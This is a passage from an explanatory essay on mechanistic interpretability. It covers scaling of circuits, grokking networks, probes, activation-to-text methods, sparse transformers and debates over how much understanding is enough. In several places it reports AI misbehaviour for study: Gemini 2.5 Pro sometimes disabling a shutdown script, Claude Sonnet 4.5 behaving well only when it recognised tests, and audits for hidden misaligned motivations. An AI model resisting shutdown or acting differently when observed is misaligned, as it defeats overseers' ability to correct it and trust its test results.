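So the mechanism carried over, but its location and size did not. The tasks were simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that models may agree less on harder tasks, which allow more solutions. The range of sizes is also narrow by current standards. The largest model has 17.5 times as many parameters as the smallest, and Kimi K3 has 1,000 times as many as the largest.

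Later work on induction heads supports the distinction between a mechanism and its parts. Pythia and OLMo models already showed turnover among these heads, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research in which some of them took on a different role in learning from examples in a prompt. Someone checking a circuit in a large model should therefore search the whole model for heads that do the same job.

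### Larger vision models were no easier to read

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger networks might be easier to understand part by part because they have more neurons to divide among their features. They compared nine image-recognition models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

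One study measured how well people could predict the behavior of 767 individual units. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then guessed which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks.

With natural images as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, against 50% for guessing. Neither more parameters nor more data made a practical difference, and the newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The test was as easy as possible, because the two new images came from the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply with slightly less extreme images, so relying on the 80% figure would greatly overestimate how well people understood the units.

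Cammarata's finding of clear neurons in the last layer of a modernized Inception v1 (another name for GoogLeNet) appears to contradict this, but it isn't evidence that size helps, because Cammarata changed the architecture and not the size. Zimmermann and colleagues also sampled units from many layers, including places where the network adds up signals from several layers. They measured people's predictions, while Cammarata judged whether a neuron had one main job.

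Both studies are about image models that are tiny compared with commercial language models. They show only that a researcher who finds clear neurons in one network can't assume that neurons will be equally clear in a larger network or one with a different architecture.

### The state of the evidence on grokking numbers

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey of the field, concludes that studies have not shown that quantitative results on grokking transfer directly to large-scale pre-training. It cites differences in the amount of data, weight decay and number of passes over the data. The survey reports only a lack of evidence, so some of the results may still hold.

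To check whether a small-network finding holds in a large model, researchers would have to predict a number before measuring it. For example, they could use small models to fit a formula for the delay between memorizing a repeated dataset and generalizing from it, then train a model several times larger and compare its delay with the formula's prediction. An explanation they fit to the larger model afterward would be much less convincing.

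Forecasts of this kind have worked for small increases in computing power. The survey describes one in which researchers fine-tuned small models on a task, measured how this changed the point at which the ability appeared, and predicted whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Training a commercial model can take billions of times as much computing power as training a grokking network.

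### Small networks as model organisms

Some researchers see grokking networks as model organisms, like the fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other animals. Eric Michaud, then at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that grokking is "a good model organism" for many aspects of deep learning. These networks are appealing largely because experiments on them take little computing power and the right answers are known.

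A team at the University of Maryland put random errors into the training data of a small network. At first the network learned the errors along with everything else. After it grokked, it gave the correct answer even for examples whose answers had been wrong in the training data. With a language model, it would be much harder to tell which answers in the training data were wrong, let alone repeat the training with different errors.

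Small networks are also good for testing methods, as the dispute over group multiplication showed. Researchers have little reason to trust a method on a large model if it fails on a small network whose workings they already know.

The main objection is that small-network experiments favor tidy answers. Researchers found circles in networks trained on modular addition, which is itself a circular task. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) examines a less convenient task, raising one number to the power of another and finding the remainder. The four-layer network in the study improved in sudden jumps that seemed to reflect real mathematical structure. Within 25 epochs, for instance, its accuracy rose from about 20% to 100% for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, all multiples of 23. But plots of the network's number embeddings, colored by properties such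 as parity, prime factors and remainders, showed no clear pattern after the jump.

A second selection effect is that explanations that work are more likely to get attention than networks nobody can decipher. Ziming Liu, one of the researchers who described the clock and pizza networks, told Quanta Magazine that in those cases "it just happens that it finds something we humans can interpret".

Defenders can reply that untidy results do get published, including the many addition networks that Liu's team couldn't explain and ARC's unsolved network with 432 parameters. The exponentiation result also doesn't prove that no structure exists, because the plots showed only two or three dimensions of the embeddings, and the structure could be in other dimensions or in later layers. Several language models also represent numbers with circles, though nobody designed them to.

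That last reply is only half convincing, because the network trained from scratch on ordinary sums had no such waves. We can learn about people from fruit flies because the two share ancestors and many genes. A grokking network and a commercial model may share an architecture and a training algorithm, but almost none of their training data, and the data made the difference in the addition experiments.

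Small language models trained on ordinary text are a sensible intermediate step because they learn from the same kind of data as commercial models. A researcher could develop a method on a grokking network and then apply it to an open family of models, from the smallest up. If a mechanism changes or disappears, the researcher will at least know which model size to examine for the reason.

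## Deciding how much detail is enough

Anyone who studies a large commercial network has to work with a partial explanation. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose. Researchers can build an alarm for one kind of behavior while ignoring nearly everything else in the network, but a promise that a model has no hidden goals is a claim about all of it.

| Purpose | What researchers have to show | Do partial methods suffice? |
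|---|---|---|
| Detecting a known behavior | A signal in the activations accompanies the behavior, even on new kinds of input | Usually, with regular retesting |
| Explaining one incident | Changing the supposed cause changes the behavior | Often |
| Ruling out a hidden behavior | Nothing in the network produces it on any input | No |
| Predicting rare failures | How often a failure occurs that no test has produced | No |

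### Detecting a known behavior

The simplest tool for this is a probe, or classifier trained on activations. To build one for deception, researchers collect texts in which the model deceives someone and similar texts in which it doesn't, and record the activations x at one layer. They then train weights w and a threshold b so that

score = w · x + b

is positive for the deceptive texts and negative for the others. For Kimi K3, this takes 7,168 multiplications per token, which is negligible compared with running the model.

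A probe's quality depends on its examples. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team warns that a lie detector could score very well on a test by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. A high score also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

Researchers can test that by steering, or adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it. Anthropic did this in pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior in existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a direction for this "evaluation awareness", the rate rose to about 8%.

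The true rate could be higher than 8%, since steering removed only part of the awareness, or lower if the steering itself made the model behave worse. But the result was enough to show that the 0% was unreliable, and the researchers didn't need to know how the model recognizes a test. SAE features, which researchers had hoped would provide cleaner directions, did no better than simple steering.

### Turning activations into words

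Someone has to decide what a probe should look for. Two newer methods produce words instead, so they can reveal something nobody thought of.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. codeKK's *jacobian-lens*, a copy of the documentation for their code, gives the formula

lens(h) = unembed(J h), where J is the average of ∂h_final/∂h.

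Here h is the list of activations at some layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. The derivative is a table of how much each number in h_final changes when each number in h changes slightly. Researchers average this table over many texts and positions, including later positions, so the lens can detect a word the model may only use several tokens later. The last step, unembed, is the model's own conversion of activations into a score for each token.

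Researchers have to calculate J only once per layer. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the running costs, monitoring a small set of words adds almost nothing to the cost of generating text. However, the lens can return only single tokens, and according to a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, it shows which concepts are present but little about how the model computed them.

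The other method trains language models to describe activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. They train the two together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions start out uninformative and improve as the reconstruction gets closer to the original.

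Dubach reports in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that, after training, the descriptions recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Dubach also notes that the training goal doesn't require English, so the two models could settle on gibberish or a private code. Dubach thinks they don't mainly because of how the developers prepare them before the joint training. Even a readable description can contain false statements, because a good reconstruction shows only that the text as a whole carries useful information. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words.

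Anthropic used these descriptions in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Noqta, a technology site, reports that they indicated unstated evaluation awareness in about 16% of tests involving destructive coding tasks and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark. The figure was under 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share. So the descriptions didn't indicate evaluation awareness everywhere, although real conversations also differ from tests in many other ways. In a release decision, such figures are mainly useful for identifying other test results that might not hold outside testing.

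### Explaining one incident

Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of math problems on a computer and learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished them. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes it did, even when the prompt included an explicit request to allow the shutdown.

The researchers started with the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They then changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, and the model complied every time, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

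The changed prompt is the important part of this evidence because written reasoning can be wrong about what a model computes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 when its attribution graph showed a different computation. The experiment answers whether this incident showed a determination to survive, though it doesn't explain how Gemini handles conflicting instructions in general. If the written reasoning had given no clue, the team would have needed slower methods, such as attribution graphs.

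### Ruling out a hidden behavior

A single example can show that a model has a behavior, but testing can't prove the behavior is absent, however many tests come back clean. Current methods are still far from reliable at finding hidden behaviors even when they exist. Noqta reports results from a benchmark in which AI agents search a model for a hidden misaligned motivation. Agents with written descriptions of the model's activations found it 12 to 15% of the time, and agents without them found it less than 3% of the time.

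This is a big improvement, but the agents still missed at least 85% of the motivations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motivation, and an audit would find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.85) ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%.

A company can honestly report that it looked and found nothing, but at this detection rate, that is little reassurance.

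### Predicting rare failures

Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation out of 10 million. A company that tests 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If the model handles 100 million conversations a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

Probes are of limited help because training one requires examples of the failure. To estimate the failure's rate without having seen it happen, researchers would have to deduce the rate from the network's structure. ARC hopes to do this but has no such estimate for a large model.

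However, people have used an explanation to predict a specific failure in a small language model that OpenAI designed to be easy to explain.

### Changing the network instead of the method

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

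Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. An early layer produces one signal for the presence of an opening quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

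Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would lower the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A detailed explanation can thus predict a model's mistakes, but explaining each of the three circuits by hand took about a day, and the tasks were far simpler than anything a company would worry about.

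The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple. They don't expect such models ever to match the best commercial ones.

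Gao and colleagues also trained "bridges" to translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model shifted toward the other mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. They suggest using bridges to study one important kind of behavior in a large model, such as deception, but have tested them only on a model with four layers.

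### Whether the small circuits are real

A replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits in sparse models on most tasks, but showed that the search can find a circuit the model doesn't use. In one test, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule the model is unlikely to have learned. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that got more than 95% of the answers right. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten parts.

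In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both names had the same gender, the whole model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

The replication removed parts by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zero gives smaller circuits, which may be less faithful. The replication's author blames this problem on the search, not the sparse training. Researchers can guard against it by testing a circuit on kinds of input that the search didn't use, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists.

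In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. By their strictest measure, they could explain only 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's model, even though it was designed for interpretation. The figure for a small Pythia model was 0.4%.

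### How far sparse networks have scaled

In a later paper, *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In each layer of their main model, only eight of 8,192 neurons can be active on any token. They looked for circuits behind 15 predictions and, for 14 of them, found a circuit of at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12. But the model has only five layers and about 22 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and was trained on short children's stories.

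In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied a larger model by modifying one that was already trained. They added a switch to each attention connection between two tokens, then trained the model to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping its loss below a chosen limit. A version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters kept 0.44% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.287. Circuits for specific tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections.

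This takes far less compute than training a sparse model from the beginning, but the feed-forward parts, which hold most of a typical model's parameters, stay as dense as before. The small rise in loss may also reflect a large loss of ability, for the reason Bushnaq gave about SAEs. The method also produces a new model, so a company that wants to rely on the simpler circuits would have to sell the modified version or show that the original works the same way.

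### How much understanding to aim for

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thinks more researchers should work on problems that partial methods can solve. Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer whole models. In 2025, the interviewer Robert Wiblin summarized Nanda's newer view as a hope that finding 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, along with other safeguards, would be enough to muddle through.

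The team's summary of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that progress toward full explanations had been disappointing, and that most methods struggle with long reasoning and with models that act on their own. It recommends picking a task that has a measurable result and is tied to a real safety problem, then trying the simplest methods first. The main example is the team's own work on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 reducing SAE reconstruction error without knowing how useful a given reduction was, and learned much more from trying SAEs on practical tasks.

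Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on sparse transformers, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that a method nobody understands can stop working without warning. He compares using one to changing a program's settings at random until an error goes away. A commenter adds that if developers use a probe to decide which models to keep or how to train them, they favor models whose bad behavior the probe misses. The pragmatic researchers can and should retest their tools on every new model, but they can only test for problems someone has thought of.

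Gao wants researchers to keep aiming for a full understanding, starting with a model as capable as GPT-1 and applying what they learn to the next one. A full understanding might let them distinguish an honest model from a scheming one that behaves identically in every test. Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can think of.

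Another commenter gives the best reply, arguing that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Allowing unlimited time for each question doesn't help, because a complete answer also has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, and backup heads make that hard even in GPT-2 small. If the goal is reduced to more reliable answers, it becomes hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. This argument is convincing against full human understanding of a commercial model, but much weaker against studying small models closely, which can still reveal mechanisms and mistakes to look for in large ones.

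ARC avoids the limits of human understanding by having algorithms find and use the explanations. It calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". Apart from the lack of results on large models, the main difficulty is knowing whether to trust the method's estimates. People can check by sampling how often a common event happens, but for rare failures, which are the main reason to use the method, they would have to rely on its record on other events. They would also have to define the failure precisely enough for an algorithm to use, which is easy for a wrong sum but hard for a harmful conversation.

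In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the search for mechanisms altogether. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They argue that because a model's weights take up terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. They also list promising methods that later disappointed, including SAEs and the months of work on Chinchilla. They instead favor representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons and use them to detect or change properties such as honesty.

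A model's size is a reason to doubt that the whole model has a short explanation, but not that a single behavior has one, like the rule for modular addition. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to criticism of the field's record by saying that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model, and it gives several similar cases. Those discoveries improved AI capabilities, but Hendrycks and Hiscott are mainly concerned with safety.

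The test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came after their essay, is a better example for safety. But it supports their alternative, representation engineering, at least as much as it supports the search for mechanisms, since the researchers steered the model with a direction across many neurons and didn't trace a circuit. Representation engineering also has trouble with unusual cases. Researchers usually find a direction for honesty by comparing examples, so the direction may not work for a kind of dishonesty missing from those examples.
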